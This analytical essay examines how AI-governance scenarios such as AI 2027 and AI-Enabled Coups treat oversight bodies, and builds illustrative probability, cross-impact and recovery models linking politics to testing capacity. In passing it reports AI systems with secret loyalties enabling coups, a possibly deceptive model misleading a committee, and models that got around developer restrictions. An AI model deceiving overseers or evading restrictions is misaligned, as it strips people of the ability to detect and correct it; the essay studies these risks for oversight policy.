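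### Loyal staff and loyal machines

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) addresses weakened checks more directly. It describes how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. The report's summary lists heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects among the most likely culprits, and warns that such a coup could happen in an established democracy.

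Davidson and colleagues start from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight and civil servants to carry out orders, and that either group can refuse. If AI systems could do those jobs and obeyed only the leader, the leader would no longer need anyone's consent. They also warn that someone might secretly build loyalty to a particular person into an AI system, or that a few officials might keep the most powerful systems for themselves.

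A leader could also win an election and then use AI to gradually weaken the checks on his power. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) lists this "autocratisation" as a separate threat from a military coup.

A minister who dismisses an institute's 60 evaluators today loses the ability to find out which models are dangerous, including the ones that worry her. If AI systems did the evaluations and reported only to her, she could dismiss all 60 people and get her results faster. The institute's technical capacity would rise even though it was no longer independent, and a scenario writer who measured capacity by counting staff would wrongly conclude that it had fallen.

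Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments increase their oversight of the leading AI projects. That would defend well against a company executive but poorly against a head of state who controls the overseers. Two of their other proposals deal with this better. AI projects would share their best systems with several stakeholders, and governments would buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. A legislature with its own access and its own testers might notice loyalties in these systems that the executive branch's testers had orders to ignore.

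Developers might reduce the need for oversight by training AI systems to obey the law, but somebody independent would still have to check that the training had worked.

### Plan A and other scenario sets

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, released a more hopeful scenario called *AI 2040*. It describes a "Plan A" in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

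*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a plan in which each country regulates its own companies and other countries verify what they are doing. About 99 percent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. Verification would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

Foreign verification could partly compensate for a national agency that has lost much of its staff. Chinese inspectors would have a strong reason to look for undeclared American data centres, however few people worked at the US agency. But judging whether a model is deceiving its developers is much harder than counting chips, and an American official could still ignore or rewrite an ambiguous test result.

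Plan A also needs capable governments from the start. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a co-author of *AI 2027*, describes the US government realising in the late 2020s that it has no control while the race continues. Somebody has to explain this to the president, and he has to believe them. A review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, finds the plan close to what "fairly competent governments" would do. Assuming competence is reasonable in a recommendation, but anyone using Plan A as a forecast has to consider how likely that competence is.

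The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, arranged its five 2025 scenarios along two axes, the speed of AI progress and the concentration of development of the most advanced systems. It started with 25 possible parameters, so it had to leave most off the axes. CFG also exchanged ideas with the *AI 2027* team, which is another reason not to treat these sets of scenarios as independent.

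CIGI, a Canadian think tank, based *AI National Security Scenarios* on a day-long exercise it ran in spring 2025 with the office that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. The paper recommends that governments immediately assess the most challenging scenarios. Talland has no testers, so it could accept that recommendation and have nobody to carry it out.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) pays more attention to how warnings are reported. It analyses a future in which the US government itself builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The project would continually assess whether it was on track to control systems smarter than people, pass warnings up through compulsory reports, and keep the option of stopping. However, the government would employ both the people who build the system and the people who decide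 whether to report a problem with it.

| Work | Does it separate law from capacity? | Can oversight weaken without repeal? | Do politics and capacity move together? | Who learns of a dangerous model, and can they act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Yes, since the committee has power but false evidence | Yes, through a narrow definition and the removal of safety sympathisers | Weakly; public anger produces a committee but no independent testers | Company researchers, then the public through a leak; the committee could act but doesn't |
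| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Less clearly, since experts arrive soon after the vote | Yes, in the months before the vote | Yes; public pressure helps bring about the vote, and experts follow | The same people; the committee acts |
| GO-Science | No; the security score measures results | Not described | Neither has a score | Varies; in Take-Off, a memo leaks and people in charge dismiss it |
| Davidson and colleagues | Partly; loyalty can change while offices stay the same | Yes, when leaders use AI to remove checks | A leader's control and technical capacity can rise as independence falls | Auditors and other stakeholders, if AI projects give them access |
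| AI Futures Project, Plan A | Partly; rules and verification are separate | The plan prepares for the deal to break down | Yes; both depend on the agreement with China | National regulators and foreign verifiers, who can act under the deal |
| CFG, the two axes | No | Not covered | Neither is an axis | Not covered |

### Treating strong governance as one quantity

Several of these works have coercive power, capacity and independence rise and fall together, although the three moved in different directions in the United States in 2026. In the slowdown ending, the committee decides to be careful, and within weeks it has better experts, better evidence and a safer model. In Augmented Growth, dangerous incidents lead to international cooperation, technical progress and sensible precautions at the same time.

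A frightening accident could persuade a government to hire testers, give them power and let them publish, but it could equally lead the government to classify everything and put a trusted political aide in charge. In a scenario with a single scale for governance, both reactions might count as "stronger governance", although the public would learn much more from the first.

In the race ending of AI 2027, the oversight committee gains authority over OpenBrain but becomes steadily less informed. A single scale of oversight capacity would hide this combination by averaging the two changes.

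### Assuming that powerful governments get good advice

The other shortcut is to assume that a government able to stop a dangerous model will also know which model to stop. Plan A depends on this assumption, and the slowdown ending also depends on it after the outside researchers arrive.

*AI 2027* is more sceptical in its early chapters. When officials discuss nationalising OpenBrain, the president defers to his advisers, tech industry leaders who tell him it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". They might be right, but they have a stake in the decision. The real export order against Anthropic in June 2026 left similar doubts about whose advice the government had taken.

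GO-Science expects more capable AI systems to be harder to evaluate, so an institute that keeps the same staff and tools will gradually understand less of what it tests and find it harder to give good advice.

### When the simplification changes the ending

One reasonable defence of these scenarios is that a short story has to leave things out. *AI 2027* already covers espionage, military strategy, economics and the inner workings of neural networks, and a chapter on civil service hiring might lose most of its readers. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. It also reports that many other branches were explored and invites readers to write their own. GO-Science likewise keeps its stories broad and expects departments to add the details they need.

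This defence works whenever the missing institution would not have changed a later decision. If the AI Safety Institute had not been at the February briefing, the Pentagon would still have wanted Agent-2 for cyberwarfare and the president would still have put off major action. More testing would not obviously have helped in July either, since the evaluators found the biological danger and OpenBrain released Agent-3-mini anyway. A department that uses GO-Science's stories to plan for unemployment can mostly ignore who tests the models.

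The defence fails at the October vote, because the committee is divided over inconclusive evidence. Suppose a public institute with its own access to Agent-4 repeats the noise experiment and confirms the suspicious result. If each of the six members who favour continuing has a separate 30 percent chance of changing sides, the chance that at least two do so is:

1 − 0.7⁶ − 6 × 0.3 × 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.58

An independent finding would then change the race ending to the slowdown ending more often than not. If each member had only a 10 percent chance of changing sides, it would do so about 11 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, and real committee members influence one another. The institute might also fail to understand a model that is better at AI research than any human. But leaving the institute out of the scenario in effect sets the probability to zero, at the one point where two votes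 decide what happens to humanity.

### How much could happen before January 2029

A slow-moving scenario could perhaps omit a few bad years at an oversight body, because a later government would have time to repair it, but recent forecasts allow much less time for repair.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. It defines this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. It also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

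Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it historically did. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. They calculate that, if this is right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*.

The team's forecasts have changed a lot within a year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that figure to about 75 percent. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. These figures measure different things, so they don't contradict the November estimate, but another large revision would not be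 surprising.

If the November forecast is right, AI could overtake the best human researchers at least a year before the current presidential term ends in January 2029. New hiring and legislation would come too late. If the shrunken institute in the staffing model began hiring 12 people a year in January 2027, it would grow only from 33 people to about 41 by December. The SAFE AI Act's main rules would start in mid-2028 or later, but in the race ending people have probably lost their last chance to control AI by the end of 2027.

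A new instruction to existing staff would work much faster, as it did at the EPA and IBAMA, if the staff were still there.

Many people doubt such early dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) includes a section on the sceptics in his survey of reactions, and reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. If it arrived in 2030, the next president would have about a year in office to prepare, starting with whatever testers the current president had left in place.

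The November forecast also depends on nobody deliberately slowing AI development. A government is more likely to order a slowdown if it has testers who can show that a model is dangerous and leaders who will listen to them. Anyone who borrows the 2027 date for a scenario is therefore making an assumption about oversight, even if no oversight body appears in the story.

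## Linking political paths to oversight capacity in a scenario

A *political path* is the course a country's politics takes during a scenario, especially how far courts, the legislature and elections constrain the executive. An author who includes both a political path and an oversight body has to decide whether to *couple* them, which means making the likely values of one variable depend on the value of the other. For instance, an author might assume that an AI institute is less likely to publish bad news in a country whose president ignores the courts. Without coupling, a scenario will sometimes contain an unlikely combination, such as a country with no working courts and an AI institute that freely publishes bad news.

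### Populist mayors and their managers

Some of the clearest evidence for a link comes from Italian towns. *A Costly Commitment*, by Bellodi, Morelli and Vannoni, uses data from 1998 to 2020 to compare towns where a populist candidate for mayor narrowly won with towns where one narrowly lost. It identifies populist parties from a standard academic list. Akhtari and colleagues made a similar comparison in Brazil.

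A populist victory raised annual turnover among senior managers by 0.13, compared with an average of 0.23. Bellodi and colleagues measure turnover as the number of managers who leave plus the number who join, divided by the total number of managers, so replacing one person counts twice. In a town with four managers, the increase is about one replacement every four years. The share of managers with a university degree fell by 13.1 percentage points, and the share of public contracts that ran over budget rose by 5.3 points.

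Bellodi and colleagues' explanation is that populists win by making simple promises that voters can easily check, and then have little use for experts who say a promise won't work. They don't discuss AI, but a promise never to slow the country's AI companies would be a similar commitment, and an evaluator who found a dangerous model would make that promise harder to keep.

The extra departures under populist Italian mayors seem to have been mostly the mayors' choice, since forced departures rose while voluntary ones hardly changed. This is uncertain, however, because the largest category in the records, "other reasons", also rose the most. The effects were much smaller among ordinary employees, whom mayors cannot easily dismiss. If AI institutes work the same way, the director and team leaders are more at risk of removal than the testers.

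Any new mayor might want new managers, so Bellodi and colleagues also compared populist newcomers with other newcomers, and the differences remained. However, they also found jumps in about 17 percent of tests at vote margins where nothing should have changed, which is a weakness in the evidence. A university degree is also a crude measure of competence.

Bellodi and colleagues expect the pattern to hold at higher levels of government where the executive is strong and has wide responsibilities. They cite a comparison of populist mayors in Padua, Italy, and Wels, Austria. The mayor of Padua pushed through restrictive policies on immigrants, while the mayor of Wels, whose office had less power, achieved little. This suggests that a scenario author should define political paths mainly by how much the executive can do unchecked, and secondarily by who wins the election.

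Evidence from comparing countries is less direct. Bellodi and colleagues cite Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, who found that income per person under populist leaders ended up more than 10 percent below the level otherwise expected. Bellodi and colleagues also cite a study that found populist governments were slower to pass health measures in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. A loss of government expertise could explain both results, but so could bad decisions by the leaders themselves.

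Political change and administrative damage have happened together in some countries. After the failed coup of 2016, Turkey's government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees by emergency decree. The same year, Poland abolished open competition for about 1,600 senior civil service posts and let politicians fill them by appointment. But these cases are well known because things went wrong. To estimate how often democratic decline damages an agency, a researcher would also have to count declining democracies whose agencies kept working normally and healthy democracies whose agencies deteriorated.

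There is reasonable evidence that politics affects administration, but none of it establishes how likely a particular AI institute is to lose its testers.

### How climate researchers projected governance

Climate researchers faced a similar problem with the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, five storylines about how societies might develop this century. Other researchers use them to study how hard it would be to cut emissions or adapt to a warmer world. The pathways included numbers for population, education and income, but described governance only in words, for example by calling institutions "effective" or "ineffective". IIASA, the research institute that hosts the pathways' database, describes governance as a key influence on whether climate policies are feasible, but says scenario studies have traditionally left it out.

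Andrijevic, Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues, in *Governance in socio-economic pathways and its role for future adaptive capacity*, supplied the missing numbers. They started with the World Bank's governance indicators, which cover six subjects, including corruption, the rule of law and government effectiveness. They averaged the six and put the result on a scale from 0 to 1. Then they estimated how governance had moved with three other variables in 173 countries between 1995 and 2015:

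governance = *β*₁ × ln(income per person) + *β*₂ × higher education + *β*₃ × gender gap in schooling + country effect + year effect

The country effect covers lasting differences that the three variables miss, such as culture, and the year effect covers events that affect every country at once. The pathways already had projections for income, education and the gender gap, so Andrijevic and colleagues could put those into the equation and calculate governance up to 2100.

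They also made assumptions about how the country effects would change. In the most optimistic pathway, they assumed that all countries would converge by 2130 on a level that only a quarter of countries exceed today. In "rocky road", a pathway of rivalry between nations, they assumed no convergence. The difference between the pathways therefore comes partly from assumptions in the storylines and only partly from the historical data.

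In the rocky road pathway, about 30 percent of the world's people still live under weak governance in 2050, defined as a governance score below the 2015 median. In the optimistic pathway, weak governance has almost disappeared by then. In the middle pathway, about 1.5 billion people still live in some 40 weakly governed countries.

An author writing about AI can borrow the general approach of making governance consistent with the rest of the story. The numbers are less useful. Germany and Japan each score almost the same in every pathway because they are rich and well educated, and most of the countries that build advanced AI or have AI safety institutes are rich too. The equation also has no variable for a president dismissing commissioners. Andrijevic and colleagues acknowledge that the pathways handle sudden deterioration badly. Even in the rocky road pathway, no country's social and economic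 development declines, although in reality Syria's stability collapsed within a few years.

They also don't specify which variable causes which. Good government may make a country richer, but wealth may also help a country afford better government. The direction of causation matters little for a consistent storyline, but it would matter to a minister who wanted to know whether raising incomes would protect her AI institute.

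The original storylines also contain little about politics. *Narrative and quantitative analysis of democratic principles in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* found that they seldom centre on participation, accountability or justice. An author who copied the climate method unchanged would therefore have a governance score but not much of a political path.

### A worked example

An author can link politics to oversight by giving each political path its own set of probabilities for the oversight body. All the figures below are invented. The example has three paths:

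- *Constrained executive*: courts, the legislature and elections can all stop the government.
- *Politicized executive*: those checks still work, but the government fills posts and controls findings for political advantage.
- *Consolidated executive*: the government dominates the courts and legislature, and is unlikely to lose an election.

An independent body can test AI models and publishes what it finds. A politically directed body can also test them, but politicians control its findings. A hollowed-out body can no longer test them, whoever controls it.

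| Political path | Chance of the path | Independent body | Politically directed body | Hollowed-out body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Politicized | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Consolidated | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

To find the overall chance of an independent body, the author multiplies the chance of each path by the chance of an independent body on that path, then adds the results:

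0.50 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.4775

The same calculation gives 0.2575 for a politically directed body and 0.265 for a hollowed-out one. The three totals add up to 1.

Suppose a second author uses the same totals but treats politics and oversight as unrelated. The chance of a consolidated executive with an independent body would then be 0.15 × 0.4775, or about 0.072, compared with 0.15 × 0.05, or 0.0075, in the linked version. In 1,000 simulated futures, this odd combination would appear about 72 times instead of 7 or 8.

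Linking political paths to oversight capacity matters less for other questions. Suppose a dangerous model appears, and the chance of a public warning is 0.65 with an independent body, 0.07 with a politically directed one and 0.02 with a hollowed-out one. The overall chance of a warning is about 0.33 with or without the link, because the link doesn't change the overall probability of each type of body. An author who only wants that average can leave the link out.

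The link matters when politics also affects what happens next. A consolidated executive might want to use the dangerous model against its opponents, who would need a warning. The link raises the chance of having both a consolidated executive and no warning from about 0.10 to 0.14. That is a much smaller change than the tenfold one, but it concerns one of the worst outcomes in the scenario.

### Changing the numbers

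Since the figures are invented, an author should find out which ones affect the result most.

| Change to the example | Independent | Politically directed | Hollowed-out | Consolidated executive with independent body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.4775 | 0.2575 | 0.265 | 0.0075 |
| Consolidated path rises to 0.30 and constrained path falls to 0.35 | 0.365 | 0.31 | 0.325 | 0.015 |
| The link is half as strong | 0.4775 | 0.2575 | 0.265 | 0.040 |
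| Constrained governments hollow out bodies three times as often | 0.3775 | 0.2575 | 0.365 | 0.0075 |
| Consolidated governments usually keep capable bodies | 0.4775 | 0.3175 | 0.205 | 0.0075 |

The half-strength link moves every row of the original table halfway towards the overall totals. In the fourth row of the table above, the constrained path has chances of 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30. In the last row, the consolidated path has chances of 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10.

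Doubling the chance of a consolidated executive raises the chance of a hollowed-out oversight body by six percentage points. Making constrained governments more careless raises it by ten points, because the constrained path is the most likely. A scenario author who focuses on how an autocrat would treat an AI institute, and gives little thought to how an ordinary parliament would, may be putting the effort in the wrong place.

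A range also shows uncertainty more honestly than a single number does. If two experts put the chance of a hollowed-out oversight body under a politicized executive at 0.25 and 0.60, the scenario writer can run the calculation with both, and doesn't need to settle the disagreement if the ending is the same.

### Cross-impact balance analysis

The probability table includes the effect of politics on oversight but not the effect of oversight on politics. A weak oversight body could affect politics by missing an AI system with a secret loyalty to the president, for instance. A visible AI accident could also affect the oversight body that failed to prevent it. Probabilities for feedback loops like these are hard to estimate.

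Weimer-Jehle (2006), in *Cross-impact balances*, proposed a method that needs only rough scores. The scenario's author lists the important variables, called descriptors, and the possible states of each. Experts then judge how strongly each state of one variable promotes or hinders each state of the others, as Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* explains. A common scale runs from −3 (strong hindrance) to +3 (strong promotion). The free software ScenarioWizard, which ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* at the University of Stuttgart maintains, does the arithmetic for large sets of variables.

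To check a scenario, the analyst adds up the scores that support each possible state. If *zᵢ* is the state of variable *i* in the scenario, and *Cᵢⱼ*(*zᵢ*, *l*) is its influence on state *l* of variable *j*, the score of that state is:

*θⱼₗ* = Σ *Cᵢⱼ*(*zᵢ*, *l*), adding over all the other variables *i*

A scenario is consistent if every variable is in its highest-scoring state, or one tied for highest, so nothing in the scenario pushes any variable to change.

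A small example uses three variables with two states each. The executive is constrained or consolidated, the oversight body is independent or hollowed-out, and there is or isn't a visible AI incident. These scores are invented too:

| Influence of | On a constrained executive | On an independent body | On a visible incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained executive | – | +2 | 0 |
| Consolidated executive | – | −2 | 0 |
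| Independent body | +1 | – | −1 |
| Hollowed-out body | −1 | – | +1 |
| Visible incident | 0 | +1 | – |
| No incident | 0 | 0 | – |

The opposite state always gets the same score with the sign reversed. For example, a constrained executive adds 2 to the score of an independent body and subtracts 2 from the score of a hollowed-out one. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009) calls a matrix whose scores cancel out in this way "standardized".

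One possible scenario combines a consolidated executive, a hollowed-out body and a visible incident. An independent body would score −2 from the executive and +1 from the incident, a total of −1. A hollowed-out body scores +1, which is higher, so the body stays hollowed-out. A hollowed-out body also supports a consolidated executive and makes incidents more likely, so the scenario is consistent. The incident creates some pressure to rebuild the body, but too little to change the result.

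| Executive | Body | Incident | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | Independent | No | Consistent |
| Constrained | Independent | Yes | Incident doesn't fit |
| Constrained | Hollowed-out | No | Nothing fits |
| Constrained | Hollowed-out | Yes | Executive and body don't fit |
| Consolidated | Independent | No | Executive and body don't fit |
| Consolidated | Independent | Yes | Nothing fits |
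| Consolidated | Hollowed-out | No | Lack of an incident doesn't fit |
| Consolidated | Hollowed-out | Yes | Consistent |

Only two of the eight combinations remain. That is useful for an author who has room for two or three stories, but the rejected combinations are still possible. A country with excellent testers can still have an AI accident. The method rejects that scenario because accidents are scored as less likely there, and it has no way to mark a scenario as unlikely but possible. It also doesn't assign probabilities to the two remaining scenarios.

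An author can treat accidents as external shocks. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) does something similar in scenarios covering 2025 to 2050, adding shocks to test whether a consistent scenario stays consistent when the world departs from the experts' judgments. In the example here, forcing an incident on the constrained country changes nothing else, because the executive and the independent body still have the highest scores.

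The result for the consolidated country depends on how strongly the incident pushes towards an independent body. If that score rises from +1 to +3, the independent body scores +1 and the hollowed-out one −1, so the scenario is no longer consistent. The analyst then moves every variable to its highest-scoring state and repeats the process until nothing changes. The body becomes independent first, and in the next round the executive becomes constrained and the incidents stop. At +2 the two states of the body would tie and the bad scenario would remain consistent. The experts' most important disagreement would therefore be about whether an autocrat frightened by an incident would hire honest testers, and the author should ask them about that directly.

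Some starting points never settle into a stable state. With the original scores, a scenario with a constrained executive, a hollowed-out oversight body and no incident switches to the opposite value on all three variables and back again indefinitely. This happens because the procedure updates all three variables at once. In real governments, laws, election results and workforces can change at very different speeds.

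### Adding time

The probability table also doesn't account for time. Read literally, it gives a country an 80 percent chance of having an independent body on the day after an election that restores a constrained executive. But the testers who left under the previous government won't all have returned by then.

Suppose a country starts with an independent body and then has two years of a politicized executive, with a 40 percent chance each year that the government hollows the body out. The chance that it survives both years is 0.6², or 0.36. A constrained executive then takes over, and a hollowed-out body has a 20 percent chance of recovering each year. If there are no further losses, the chance of having an independent body *n* years later is:

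1 − 0.64 × 0.8ⁿ

Oversight capacity recovers to 0.49 after one year and 0.59 after two, and takes more than five years to reach the 0.80 in the table. Two bad years therefore affect the scenario for the next presidential term and beyond.

A politically directed body should recover much faster than one that has lost its staff, because it still has its testers. If its chance of recovery were 80 percent a year, the figure would reach 0.87 after one year. The quick rise in enforcement at the American and Brazilian environmental agencies supports a high rate for directed bodies, and the slow rehiring at CISA supports a low rate for bodies that have lost their staff. Scenario authors therefore have good reason to keep the two kinds of weak body separate.

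Meanwhile, AI models keep improving. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) measure this progress by a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete half the time. They estimate that time horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours.

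At that rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year:

2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10

If an institute stopped testing for one year, models could do tasks of around 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by the time it resumed. Over the 4.7 years of decline and recovery in the staffing model, task horizons would grow more than 50,000-fold, which mainly shows that the trend can't reliably be extended that far.

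The one-year figure is more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. A 10 percent error would mean growth of between eightfold and thirteenfold instead of tenfold. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and one plausible systematic error could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

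In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Today's best models are far past that range, so the finding casts more doubt on how impressive the early growth was than on the forecast for next year.

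*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises a more serious objection by comparing METR-based estimates of AI time horizons with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. If Naam is right, an institute that loses a year may have less to catch up on. But tests for dangerous abilities may resemble METR's tasks more than messy office work, because an attack on a computer network either succeeds or fails.

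METR's separate estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed is also uncertain, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the estimate.

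An author can use these figures to decide how much an oversight body can recover. In a story that ends in 2028, a body that is hollowed out at the start will probably still be hollowed out at the end, whatever happens in the elections. In a story that runs to 2040, the body has time to recover and collapse again, and the political path matters more than the starting point.

### Weak bodies in democracies and capable ones in autocracies

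One objection to coupling is that healthy democracies also hollow out agencies. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, and the US centre had a tiny budget under Biden. In the worked example, a hollowed-out body has a 19 percent chance of being in a country with a constrained executive (0.05 ÷ 0.265). If constrained governments hollow out bodies three times as often as the example assumes, as in the fourth row of the table of changes, the chance is 41 percent.

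The objection is right about democracies, and an author should answer it by raising the number in the table. It would rule out coupling only if oversight bodies were hollowed out equally often on every political path. The Italian results are evidence against that, at least for senior staff in local government.

Authoritarian governments can also run capable agencies. One party has governed Singapore since 1959, yet the country regularly places at or near the top of the World Bank's government effectiveness ranking, and it has an AI safety institute. Since August 2023, companies in China have had to complete a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. Officials check, among other things, whether the chatbot's answers are politically acceptable. China's regulators can therefore keep a chatbot off the market, which the US centre cannot do.

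These examples show that authoritarian governments can have capable oversight bodies, but they are poor evidence that such bodies would be independent. A ruler who fears losing control of an AI system has equally good reasons to employ excellent testers and to keep their results to himself, so he would be better informed but the public would not. In the version of the example where consolidated governments usually keep capable bodies, the chance of a hollowed-out body falls from 0.265 to 0.205, but the chance of an independent one doesn't change.

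Some autocrats may not bother to remove experts. Bellodi and colleagues suggest that where jobs already go to cronies, a populist has less reason to replace anyone. They also mention theoretical work in which experts pretend to be less expert than they are until the government changes. An institute staffed by such people would seem to have lost its expertise, but it might recover faster than outsiders expect.

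### When an incident changes policy

A government can also change its AI policy while the country's politics stay the same. In January 2025, Trump ordered officials to end the Biden administration's measures on advanced AI, and that July his administration's plan called for removing regulatory barriers to AI. Eleven months later, he signed the order on cyber testing and the national security memorandum. Klare attributes the change partly to models that got around their developers' restrictions and partly to the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos. A scenario author who assigned one level of oversight to the whole presidency would have missed this change.

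Fear of the technology was only part of the cause. Klare also points to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the June memorandum lets the government end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against administration policy. The new tests also did not make evaluators more independent.

The simplest way to include such reversals is to give a political path two sets of probabilities, one with an incident and one without. Suppose that, under a politicized executive, an incident lowers the chance of a hollowed-out body from 0.40 to 0.15 and raises the chance of a politically directed one from 0.40 to 0.65. If incidents happen half the time on that path, the overall chance of a hollowed-out body falls from 0.265 to about 0.22, while the chance of an independent body stays at 0.4775. A scenario author who thinks a government frightened by an incident would let its testers publish can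 raise that last number too, but the American experience of 2026 gives little reason to expect this.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The most technical objection is that weak oversight can be both a sign of democratic decline and a result of it, so the reasoning can become circular. Suppose an author reads that a government has gutted its AI institute and infers that the country has a politicized executive. If the author then looks up "politicized executive" in the table and concludes that the AI institute is probably weak, the conclusion only repeats what the news report said.

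The error also distorts the estimate of the country's politics. In the worked example, the chance of a constrained executive is 0.50 before the state of the oversight body is known. If the body turns out to be hollowed-out, Bayes' rule lowers that chance to 0.19. This inference is legitimate because hollowed-out bodies are more common on the other two paths. But if the author counts the same fact again, perhaps because it also appears in an index of administrative quality, the chance falls to 0.05. The country then seems almost certain to lack a constrained executive, though the only evidence is that one office lost its staff.

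Composite indexes make it easy to reason in a circle by accident. The average that Andrijevic and colleagues used combines government effectiveness with voice and accountability, so it mixes the quality of the civil service with the state of democracy. If a scenario writer used it to choose a political path, and then used that path to predict an agency's quality, they would partly be predicting the index from itself.

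The remedy is to judge the political path only on evidence from outside the oversight body: whether the government obeys court rulings it dislikes, whether the legislature can force it to hand over documents, and whether the opposition can win an election and take office. If all three are true and the AI institute is still empty, the scenario has a constrained executive and a hollowed-out oversight body, a combination with a probability of 0.05 in the example.
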